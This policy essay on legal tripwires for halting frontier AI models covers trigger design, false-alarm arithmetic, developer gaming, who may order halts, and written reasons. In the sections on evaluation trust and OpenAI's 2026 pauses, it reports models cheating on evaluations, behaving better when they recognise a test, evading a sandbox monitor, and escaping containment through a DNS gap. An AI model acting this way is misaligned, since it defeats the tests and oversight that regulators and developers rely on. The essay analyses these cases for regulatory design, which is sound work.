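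Confirmed harm is a lagging trigger for AI, as capital is for banks. Benchmark trends also lag, because they show that research has sped up only after it has happened. Anthropic tried to avoid this delay by counting the changes it expects as well as those it observes, but outsiders then have to take its forecasts largely on trust.

### A drafting test

Before adopting a trigger, a drafter should ask whether two informed outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether it had been met.

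Anthropic's research threshold does badly on this test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A day after METR published, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had been crossed. She works at METR but did not take part in the study and read only the public version. She was also considering evidence up to October, which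 explains some of the disagreement.

The wording is part of the problem, because reasonable people will differ over what is "plausible", what they "expect" and what counts as "substantially attributable" to automation. Access to evidence is a separate problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the researchers who saw that evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

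A trigger that depends on judgement can still work if the drafter ties it to an observable event. The law could name three independent testing bodies, give them a right to access the developer's data, and treat the trigger as met when two of them certify in writing that the threshold has been crossed. Outsiders who disagreed with the bodies' judgement could still agree that the certificates had been issued.

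The trigger suggested for the Friday case is a copy of a frontier model running on machines its developer does not control. This is a better trigger, but its wording should be more precise. Developers routinely run their models on rented machines, so "without the developer's authorisation" would be clearer than "does not control". The drafter also has to say whether a compressed or retrained copy counts.

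A trigger can easily be tested before a bill passes. Two people who have not discussed the draft could each read the file on a past incident and write down whether the trigger was met, and at what hour. The hour would show whether the trigger lags behind the danger, which agreement alone would not reveal. In February 2023, a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, any two accountants would have agreed that it was well capitalised.

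## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed alarms and gaming

Even if two outsiders would agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold may be in the wrong place. If it is too low, the regulator will halt many safe models, and if it is too high, the regulator will miss dangerous ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does, how common dangerous models are and how good the test is.

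### When a halt is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of halting a model that turns out to be safe. Let B be what a halt saves when the model really is dangerous, after subtracting the cost of the halt itself. If the probability of danger is p, a halt gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × c. It is worth ordering when the gain is larger, which works out as

p > c / (c + B)

If a needless halt does 1 unit of harm and a needed one prevents 99, the regulator should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent.

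Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. They warn that it goes wrong if the definition of the disease includes the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent, because the outcome then counts twice.

Drafters of AI tripwires could make a similar mistake. "Danger" might mean that a model can help someone build a weapon, or that someone will actually use it to build one. Under the first meaning, B must be an average that includes the many cases in which nobody tries to build one. An official who combined that average with the probability of an actual attack would discount for the same uncertainty twice and act too late.

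The formula does not determine the values of c and B. If B were a million times c, the regulator should act on a one-in-a-million chance, which would mean halting almost everything. Because this ratio sets the threshold, the legislature should choose it openly. The value of c should include customers' losses and the credibility the regulator loses with each false alarm.

Officials may not follow the rule even then. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all of them physicians, cases with different ratios of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio fell, as the rule predicts. But even though the researchers had told them the probability above which treatment was justified, a model that added regret and intuition to the calculation matched their choices better. An official who has just halted a safe model may likewise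 hesitate to halt the next one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 200 new models is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 20,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 19,900 are safe, so the test flags 90 dangerous models and 995 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 90 in 1,085 chance of being dangerous, or about 8 percent.

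Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a fairly accurate test, with a small error rate on safe models and a high detection rate on dangerous ones, will produce far more false alarms than true ones.

With c at 1 and B at 99, the regulator should still halt every flagged model, because the chance that a halt is needed is 8 percent, well above the 1 percent threshold. The 995 needless halts lose 995 units, while the 90 needed ones gain 8,910. But the public would see eleven mistakes for each success, and might not recognise the success because the disaster it prevented never happened.

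Frequent testing makes an early false alarm likely. If a test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models and developers test 40 of them, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent, assuming the errors are independent. To reduce that probability to 5 percent, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 safe model in 780, and making a test that strict usually means missing more dangerous models. A legislature should therefore publish the expected share of false alarms when it adopts the tripwire. Opponents will find it harder to present the first false alarm as proof of failure if the government predicted it.

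### What a second test adds

Now suppose the regulator gives every flagged model a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. The second test flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about 50 of the 995 safe ones, so a model flagged by both tests has about a 62 percent chance of being dangerous. But the two tests together catch only 81 percent of dangerous models, down from 90 percent with the first test alone.

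The table compares this rule with the alternatives for the same 20,000 models. Each needless halt counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each dangerous model that is not halted counts as a loss of B, the amount a halt would have saved.

| Halt the model if | Needless halts | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if B is 99 | Total cost if B is 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
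| Either test flags it | 1,940 | 1 | 2,039 | 2,939 |
| The first test flags it | 995 | 10 | 1,985 | 10,985 |
| Both tests flag it | 50 | 19 | 1,931 | 19,031 |

When B is 99, the three testing rules have nearly the same average loss. A regulator could therefore require both alarms before halting, and avoid almost all the needless halts, with little or no increase in average loss. This similarity is partly a coincidence of the numbers. When B is 999, the average loss from requiring both alarms is more than six times the loss from halting on either.

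The table also leaves out time. A second test may take days, and a dangerous model could do damage in that time. This is a reason to impose a short hold at the first alarm, and a longer halt only if the second test confirms it. If a hold causes a fiftieth of the loss of a full halt, holding all 995 safe models that the first test flags causes a loss of about 20 units. The second test clears 945 of them, so their developers lose a few days instead of months. A clean second result is also less embarrassing for the regulator, because it said from the start that the hold was for testing.

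But a model that fails the first test and passes the second still has about a 0.94 percent chance of being dangerous, only just below the 1 percent threshold. If B were more than about 105, the regulator should keep the model on hold even after it passed the second test. The regulator would then need a better second test, because a pass on one of this quality could not justify a release.

### When tests share their mistakes

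Real tests rarely make independent errors. Models that can recite textbooks but can't guide laboratory work might score highly on two biology tests, and both tests would then wrongly flag them. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general formula. The probability that both tests wrongly flag a healthy animal is the product of their separate false-alarm rates plus a covariance, which measures how far their errors coincide. In the AI example the product is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, so even a small covariance can far exceed it.

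| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Safe models flagged twice | Probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 50 | 62% |
| 20% | 199 | 29% |
| 50% | 498 | 14% |

These figures keep detection at 81 percent. If the tests also tend to catch the same dangerous models, detection falls less. In the extreme case, the second test repeats the first, and the regulator is back at 8 percent.

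Research on AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers suggests that the overlap can be strong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones, and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. These results are not about tests for dangerous capabilities, but they are a reason to doubt a second opinion from another laboratory that uses a similar AI grader.

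The second test should instead look for a different kind of evidence. If the first test is an automated set of questions, the second could be a trial in which people attempt a harmless version of the dangerous task with the model's help. But a different kind of evidence isn't enough on its own. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two COVID-19 tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the virus may have gone, so a doctor who insisted on two positive results could miss a real infection.

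### How far to trust an evaluation

No regulator can yet replace the invented 90 and 5 percent with measured figures, because there is no large collection of models known to be dangerous to try the tests on. Current research does show both false alarms and missed alarms.

Cheating can cause false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sets them hacking tasks with rules about what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break those rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution. A model that finds the answer this way appears to have a skill it may lack. Asking the model afterwards does not solve this, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff review the transcripts by hand and believe that no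 undetected cheating has affected their published results, but a regulator may not have time for such checks in an emergency.

Missed alarms can occur when a model behaves better because it recognises a test. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

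A model that considers whether it is being tested may still judge wrongly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured detection by asking 12 models to classify transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best. The study asked the models outright, so it doesn't show how often they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested.

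Less evidence exists on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated how the behaviour changed. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers tentative evidence. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1.

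A regulator should therefore give a pass less weight than an alarm that survives a check for cheating. In the example, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 0.5 percent to about 0.05 percent. If test awareness reduced the detection rate from 90 percent to 50 percent, a pass would lower it only to about 0.26 percent.

Monitoring a model in use can supply further evidence, but it also misses things. AISI asked models to try to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The model, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about a sixth of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the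 escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

### How developers might respond

Developers will know roughly where the threshold is and will plan around it, but the calculations so far assume that a developer builds its model, submits it and waits.

Companies in other industries game rules that begin at a certain size. Many French labour rules used to start at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that the number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees, a pattern called bunching. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found that the bunching was far weaker in official employment records than in the figures firms reported about themselves. Some firms seem to have under-reported their size rather than limited their hiring.

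In the United States, companies were exempt from a costly audit rule if outsiders held less than $75 million of their shares. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman reported in 2009 that some companies stayed below the limit by investing less, paying out more cash and reducing the number of shares that outsiders held. The last method lowered the measured value without making the company smaller.

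Bunching can mean that the rule has worked, as when a developer weakens its model's ability to design pathogens in order to stay below a threshold for that ability. It is a problem when a developer can lower the measurement without reducing the danger, which is easiest with an indirect measure such as training compute. A developer could split one large project into several training runs, each below the limit, and combine the results. Gomez and colleagues point to a remedy in the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, which require firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause. An AI law could require developers to add together related training runs in the same way. California's law, unlike the EU rules, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up.

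A developer might also rush to act before a threshold applies, much as traders may sell before a trading halt. The most worrying case is a developer that publishes a model's weights the week before the rule takes effect, because no later order can recall the copies. A legislature can weaken this incentive by covering models that were already in training when it introduced the bill, and by enforcing the law soon after it passes.

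The hardest response to detect is for a developer to stop testing for danger. In the example, an untested model has a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, which is below the 1 percent threshold, so the regulator would not intervene. A developer that tests its model has about a 5 percent chance of triggering a hold. Testing can therefore only hurt the developer, although the tripwire depends on it. The law has to remove the advantage of not testing by requiring the test and treating a missing result as a reason for a hold.

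It should also require developers to report every run. A dangerous model passes the test 10 percent of the time, so if repeated tests were independent, a developer that tried ten times and kept the best result would have a 65 percent chance of passing.

Outside testing solves this problem only if the developer cannot skip it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. This shows that submission was the company's choice, though not that the company feared the result.

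### Secret thresholds, margins and random checks

It is better to publish the threshold and keep only the test questions secret. A secret threshold would make bunching just below it difficult, but a careful developer would not know how to comply, and outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had applied the same threshold to a company it disliked. Developers would also learn roughly where the threshold was from the first few orders.

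A safety margin means acting somewhat below the level at which the danger begins, in case a test understates what a model can do. It also produces more false alarms, and it does not prevent bunching, because developers will gather below the new threshold instead. Increasing duties gradually does more to reduce bunching, because a developer has little reason to distort its work to avoid the first threshold if crossing it brings only an extra test and a report.

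Random checks can discourage developers from misreporting the measurement. The regulator could inspect the records of some projects reported as below the threshold, without announcing which ones in advance. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit by hiding a run and the regulator inspects a tenth of these projects. If an inspection always uncovers the hidden run, the penalty must exceed 10 units to make hiding unprofitable. The penalty would be for the false report, not for building a dangerous model, so developers that report honestly would not face it.

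Surprise also helps against models that recognise tests. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring cars on ordinary roads. A regulator could similarly compare a model's test results with samples of its behaviour in real use, with users' personal details removed. It could also repeat peralice's experiment on a larger scale, running the same task with and without a line that reveals the test. If the behaviour changes a lot, a clean result should not be enough to end a hold.

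## Deciding who acts and what they may order

Even a well-placed threshold is useless unless someone acts when a model crosses it. In the Friday-night case, someone has to find out whether the reported copy is a frontier model, choose a response and stop the machines. The law should settle in advance who does each job.

### Four separate jobs

Intervention involves detecting a possible trigger, confirming it, ordering a measure and carrying out the order. On Friday night, the cloud company detects the copy. An independent testing body could confirm what the copy is by examining the files and questioning the developer. An official at the regulator then signs an order, and the cloud company freezes the account.

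An agency that did all four jobs could look for evidence to support an order it already wanted, and no outsider would be well placed to object. The Commerce Department came close to this with its June order. A developer in sole charge is tempted to overlook evidence for stopping, because it loses money by stopping.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. But the leaders who can overrule the group are also responsible for the company's revenue. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run its own project to build human-level AI. It recommends that one team estimate the risks and another manage them, and that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to block the training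 of new models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* (2026) is a fictional account of how a similar division might work under a future federal law. Examiners based permanently at a developer watch how it behaves, while specialists from a national laboratory test its models. When the testers find stronger hacking skills than the developer reported, the lead examiner gives the developer seven days to respond, and the model stays out of internal use in the meantime. Examiners who spend years at one company may grow too sympathetic to it, so it makes sense for other people to run the tests. Seven days would be far too long to wait if a model had escaped, and the scenario reserves a separate emergency order for imminent and severe harm.

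Dividing the work can cause delays, because a warning may sit in somebody's inbox at every step. The US government reduced a similar delay with CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the time such intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one in the system's first year. Any government official could write a message, according to a 1979 description, and the National Security Agency then sent it to every recipient at once. An AI regulator could run a similar desk for developers' staff, cloud companies and outside testers. The desk would forward each warning to the testing body and the duty official at the same time, so that neither had to wait for the other to pass it on.

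The company that carries out an order should check that it is genuine, since forging one would be an easy way for a rival to shut the company down. It should not reopen the question of whether the model is dangerous, which can wait for the review.

### Who should give the order

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Hours, once aides have the minister's attention | Borrowed from advisers | Direct, through the legislature and elections |
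| Independent agency | Hours, with an official on duty | Good, if it can hire and keep testers | Indirect, through the legislature and courts |
| Expert panel | Slower, because members must meet and may disagree | Best | Weak, because voters cannot remove them |
| Judge | Hours for a simple request, longer if the company contests it | Usually little knowledge of AI | Written reasons and appeals |

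Lutnick's letter shows how quickly a minister can act, but also how easily people suspect a politician of punishing a company. An agency has more distance from politics, although reports that Commerce's AI testers answered informally to a White House office suggest that it can lose that distance. An expert agency can also be slow, as the FAA was in grounding the 737 MAX.

Experts are better at confirming that a trigger has been met than at deciding how to respond. They can judge whether a model can design a pathogen, but the decision to cut off a million users is partly political. Some proposals would require a judge to approve the intervention first. This protects the company best, but a judge who hears only the regulator's side at short notice may have little basis for refusing.

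The agency is the best choice for short, reversible orders, as long as an outside body confirms the trigger. A minister or a board could decide on longer orders, where there is time to consider the wider consequences, and a judge could review both kinds afterwards.

### One signature or several

Requiring several signatures makes a rash or corrupt order less likely, but the regulator may not be able to collect them at midnight. Suppose a three-member board handles emergencies. Each member has an 80 percent chance of answering within an hour and a 10 percent chance of judging a case wrongly, and these chances are independent. The last two columns assume that every member whose signature might count has answered.

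| Signatures needed | Chance of reaching enough members in an hour | Chance of halting a safe model | Chance of refusing to halt a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named member | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two signatures out of three works better than requiring one on every measure. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates needless halts, but it lets any member block a necessary one. The advantage of two out of three shrinks if the members make the same mistakes, as they might if they all read the same hurried summary.

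Even that rule fails to reach enough people about one time in ten, so the law needs a default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the default the company adopted for its own research, which is to pause when in doubt. When monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

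A government could use the same default for mild measures. If two members had not answered within an hour, the duty official could sign a 72-hour freeze alone, which would lapse unless the board approved it in that time. A shutdown that might endanger hospital patients should still need two signatures, with deputies available so that a missed call rarely prevents a decision. The record should show who did not answer, because a member might ignore the call to avoid making the decision.

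### A graded response

An official who can only shut a model down or leave it alone will sometimes overreact or fail to act when needed, so a graded response adds milder measures.

| Measure | Harm it prevents | Cost to users | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Loss of the logs and files that show what happened | Almost none, apart from some privacy | Yes |
| Restrict some users | Misuse by particular accounts or groups | High for them, none for others | Yes, though they may lose work |
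| Slow the service | Attacks that need many requests or agents | Delays | Yes |
| Disable a capability | One dangerous use, such as writing cyberattacks | Loss of similar harmless uses | Usually |
| Suspend the model | All use of the hosted model for a fixed time | Loss of service, with possible failures in systems that depend on it | The service can return, but harm from the outage may remain |
| Shut the model down | Continued use, with no restart date | The same, plus the cost of moving to another model | Technically, if the developer keeps the weights |
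| Stop training | New capabilities, or an escape during training | None at first, then a later release | Yes, from a saved copy |

Officials should choose the mildest measure likely to prevent the harm, but they need not try every milder one first. Slowing an escaped model would only give it more time, so the regulator should freeze the account immediately. Slowing a service makes sense against an attack by a thousand agents but not against a single answer that helps someone build a weapon. In June, disabling one capability might have been enough, since Anthropic's new classifier later did something similar.

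Mild measures can rest on weaker evidence, because mistaken ones do less harm. An order to preserve logs needs little more than a credible report. Stopping training is drastic for the developer, but it may harm the public less than suspending a service, since nobody yet depends on the unfinished model.

An emergency order should not require a developer to delete a model's weights. Deletion cannot be undone, and it destroys evidence that investigators and the developer's lawyers may need. If the frozen weights are at risk of theft, the regulator can order better security while a court considers whether to order their deletion.

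### Hospitals and other users who depend on the model

Suspending a widely used model could do more harm than it prevents. A hospital might rely on the model to check prescriptions, or a power company might use it to schedule repairs. The regulator needs a register of such customers before an emergency, because otherwise it will learn who they are only when their systems fail.

An order could exempt users such as hospitals. This suits cases of misuse, such as criminals exploiting a jailbreak, because a hospital with verified staff accounts poses little risk. Commerce similarly let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. If the model itself is behaving dangerously, though, an exemption would leave it running where it could do some of the worst damage.

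Those customers then need a replacement, most obviously an older version of the model. The developer would have to keep that version ready, with enough machines to run it, and the hospital would have to test its software with the older version beforehand. The older version might have the same problem, just as Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit as Fable 5. A regulator should therefore test the fallback for the same danger before approving it, and the hospital should still know how to work without any model.

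*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends fail-safe mechanisms in power grids, supply chains and stock markets to keep failures caused by AI from spreading between systems. The same mechanisms would help if a model suddenly became unavailable.

### What halting requires technically

An order achieves nothing unless someone can find and control the machines. The same study grades the technology for doing so. It gives a "high" grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remains, to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting chips at the level of the data centre, for example with kill switches. It gives a low grade to controls built into the chips themselves, software monitoring and controls on personal computers. The three researchers call these grades preliminary, and a high grade does not mean that any government has the staff or legal power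 to use the technology.

In an emergency, investigators would first look for the machines running the model, perhaps through their internet addresses. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance platforms could check customers' identities to keep the model from renting more machines or earning money. According to the study, shutting down the copies would be fairly straightforward if they were all in data centres, but might be impossible if they had spread across personal computers. The last resorts the study lists for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Either could shut down hospitals, which a careful order would try to protect. It is therefore best to act while the copies are still in a few data centres.

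Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose hardware that could automatically shut down large groups of chips when they exceed a computing limit. They acknowledge that this hardware is not ready. It would also work better against an oversized training run than against an escaped model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Their proposal also separates enforcing a rule from verifying compliance, which is more useful now. After the cloud company freezes the account, someone else should check that no copy is still running.

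### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused parts of its own work several times since July, which gives some idea of what a developer can do when it wants to stop. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

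The next pause came after a model escaped on September 20. While training on a search task, the model exploited a gap in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

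OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It announced the pause about five days after starting it. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to have to pause again. It scrapped the training run of the model involved and planned a new one.

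In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop models. A central system now tracks the models running on OpenAI's research machines and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says the delay occurs because the system briefly saves the result of its check on whether a model may keep running. A withdrawn permission therefore does not take effect immediately. The halt works even if the researcher who wrote a program did not include a way to stop it. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. That is a safe design for research, but in a hospital, a similar design would stop the model whenever the control system failed.

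The 35 seconds are counted from the moment somebody decides to stop. If someone had used such a system as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the escape. If they had first spent two hours looking for someone with authority, the system would have saved little time. The system covers OpenAI's research machines, so the figure does not measure how quickly the company could cut off its customers or find a stolen copy elsewhere.

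These pauses make it harder to argue that a frontier developer cannot stop for a week or two. They are weaker evidence about how a developer would respond to an order it opposed, because OpenAI chose when to stop and resume and could rely on its own engineers to make the halt work.

### Testing the chain with drills

A regulator should test before an emergency whether its officials can be reached and whether a shutdown works. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) recommends regular drills in which regulators time how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. The drills would also test regulators' contacts with developers and cloud companies, much as stock exchanges rehearse trading halts.

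A useful drill for the Friday case would begin without warning, outside office hours, with a report to the cloud company's security desk. The copy would be a harmless model on a real rented machine, so that the company could freeze it. Observers would record when each person learned of the problem, when the testing body confirmed it, when an official signed and when the machine stopped, so that they could see which step caused any delay.

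The September escape was in effect an unplanned drill, and it shows why the test has to continue until the machine stops. The alarm worked and a person responded promptly, so a test that ended there would have counted as a success. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. This tests containment, but a regulator also needs to test what people do after a model escapes.

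Some drills should include a failure. The organisers could disable the automatic stop, make two board members unreachable or send the cloud company a forged order that it ought to reject. In other drills, the trigger should not have been met, so that officials practise declining to act. A hospital could switch to its fallback model for an hour and then switch back, since a halt imposed in seconds may take days to reverse if nobody has practised restarting the service.

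## Explaining the order

When an order stops an AI system, its owner and the people who relied on it will want to know why. Lutnick gave no reasons in his June letter. If he had, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have checked his reasoning.

### What the statement should contain

For the Friday-night case, a one-page statement might look like this. The details are invented.

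| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger met | A copy of a frontier model is running without its developer's authorisation. An independent testing body certified this at 11:20 p.m. |
| Evidence and its uncertainty | The files match the developer's unreleased model. Nobody yet knows who started the copy or whether there are others. |
| Legal basis | The section of the law that allows a 72-hour freeze |
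| Why milder measures would not do | Slowing the account would leave the copy able to move to other machines. |
| When the order ends | Monday at 11:45 p.m., or earlier if the developer shows that it authorised the copy |
| How to contest it | The duty judge's telephone number and the documents to send |

Officials will be most tempted to leave out the uncertainty, because it makes the order look weaker. But if the alarm turns out to be false, an official who admitted the doubt when issuing the order will be easier to trust next time. The condition for lifting the order matters most to the developer, which can start working to meet it at once.

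Writing the statement can also improve the order. If a statement had been required in June, Lutnick would have had to explain why a ban on Canadians was the right response to a jailbreak that any American could use.

The regulator can draft the legal basis and the instructions for contesting the order long before an emergency. It should write the rest when the emergency occurs, because a paragraph on evidence that would fit an order against a different model equally well doesn't explain why the regulator issued this one.

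### Who hears what, and when

| Audience | Deadline | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and the cloud company | With the order | The one-page statement, and enough detail to find the fault |
| A legislative committee and the reviewing judge | 48 hours | The whole file, including secret evidence and any objections from officials who disagreed |
| The public | 48 hours | A summary naming the model, the trigger and the end date, with advice for users |
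| Everyone | 90 days after the order ends | A fuller account of what happened, including whether the danger was real |

The judge needs the file before the 72-hour freeze ends, since the regulator may ask to extend the freeze. The public summary could come later if publishing it immediately would warn whoever is running the copy. That reason would rarely justify a delay for a popular model, because its users notice within minutes that it is gone.

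International health law has a similar deadline. A country that delays travellers or goods for more than 24 hours because of an outbreak may act first, but it must send the World Health Organization (WHO) its justification within 48 hours. WHO reminded governments of this rule early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in its *Statement on the second meeting* (2020).

### The legal force of reasons

American courts generally judge an agency's order only on the reasons the agency gave for it. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It based the refusal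 on what it took to be the courts' existing rules for people in positions of trust.

The justices replied that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers had also argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the order. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it acted, so the Court sent the case back. It held that an agency's grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained".

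The Court did not demand polished writing, so a plain page written at midnight could be enough. Justice Hugo Black still objected that judges could use demands for an explanation to trap agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". His objection has some force, because the Commission then "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1947 sequel, *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. This time the Court upheld the decision, so the managers got a better explanation but still did not get their shares.

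The Court applied the rule strictly in 2020, when it reviewed the government's attempt to end a programme of deportation protection for people who had entered the country illegally as children. Nine months after the original decision, a new homeland security secretary had offered further reasons for it. The justices held that she could expand on the original reasons but could rely on new ones only by making a new decision.

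So the Friday-night page can be short, but it has to include every ground the regulator intends to rely on. If testers discover on Sunday that the model can also design pathogens, the regulator should issue a second order rather than add the discovery to the reasons for the first.

The stated reasons must also be the real ones. In 2018, the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found that his department had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request" from the Justice Department, as quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman that Census Citizenship Question Was Added*. The Court sent the decision back in June 2019 by five votes to four. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) notes that it did so even though Ross's stated rationale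 was reasonable and reasonably explained. With the census forms due at the printer, the government dropped the question two weeks later.

A company cannot count on winning this way. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that the Supreme Court had never struck down an agency's action as pretextual, according to the Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019). Challengers also need evidence of the hidden motive, which is usually in the agency's files. Still, if internal messages showed that officials had halted a model to punish its developer, a court might strike down even an order that carefully explained the risk of cyberattacks.

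These cases might not have helped Anthropic in June. The census ruling applied the Administrative Procedure Act, and most export-control decisions are exempt from that Act. A new AI law should therefore state expressly that judges will review emergency orders on the reasons given at the time.

### Whether explaining makes people accept an order

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the idea that people obey authorities they regard as fair. His *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. Residents who thought the police and courts acted fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and those who regarded them as legitimate reported breaking the law less, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. But this correlation may arise because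 law-abiding people have a better opinion of the police.

Experiments, which can separate cause from effect, have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations either to normal practice or to a script in which officers explained the purpose of the test and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though only about 13 percent of all drivers returned the questionnaire. A similar trial in Scotland found no such benefit, and drivers were less satisfied when officers used the new approach. Lorraine Mazerolle, who led the Queensland trial, also led a 2013 review of such policing programmes. It found gains in satisfaction and cooperation but no statistically significant effect on legitimacy.

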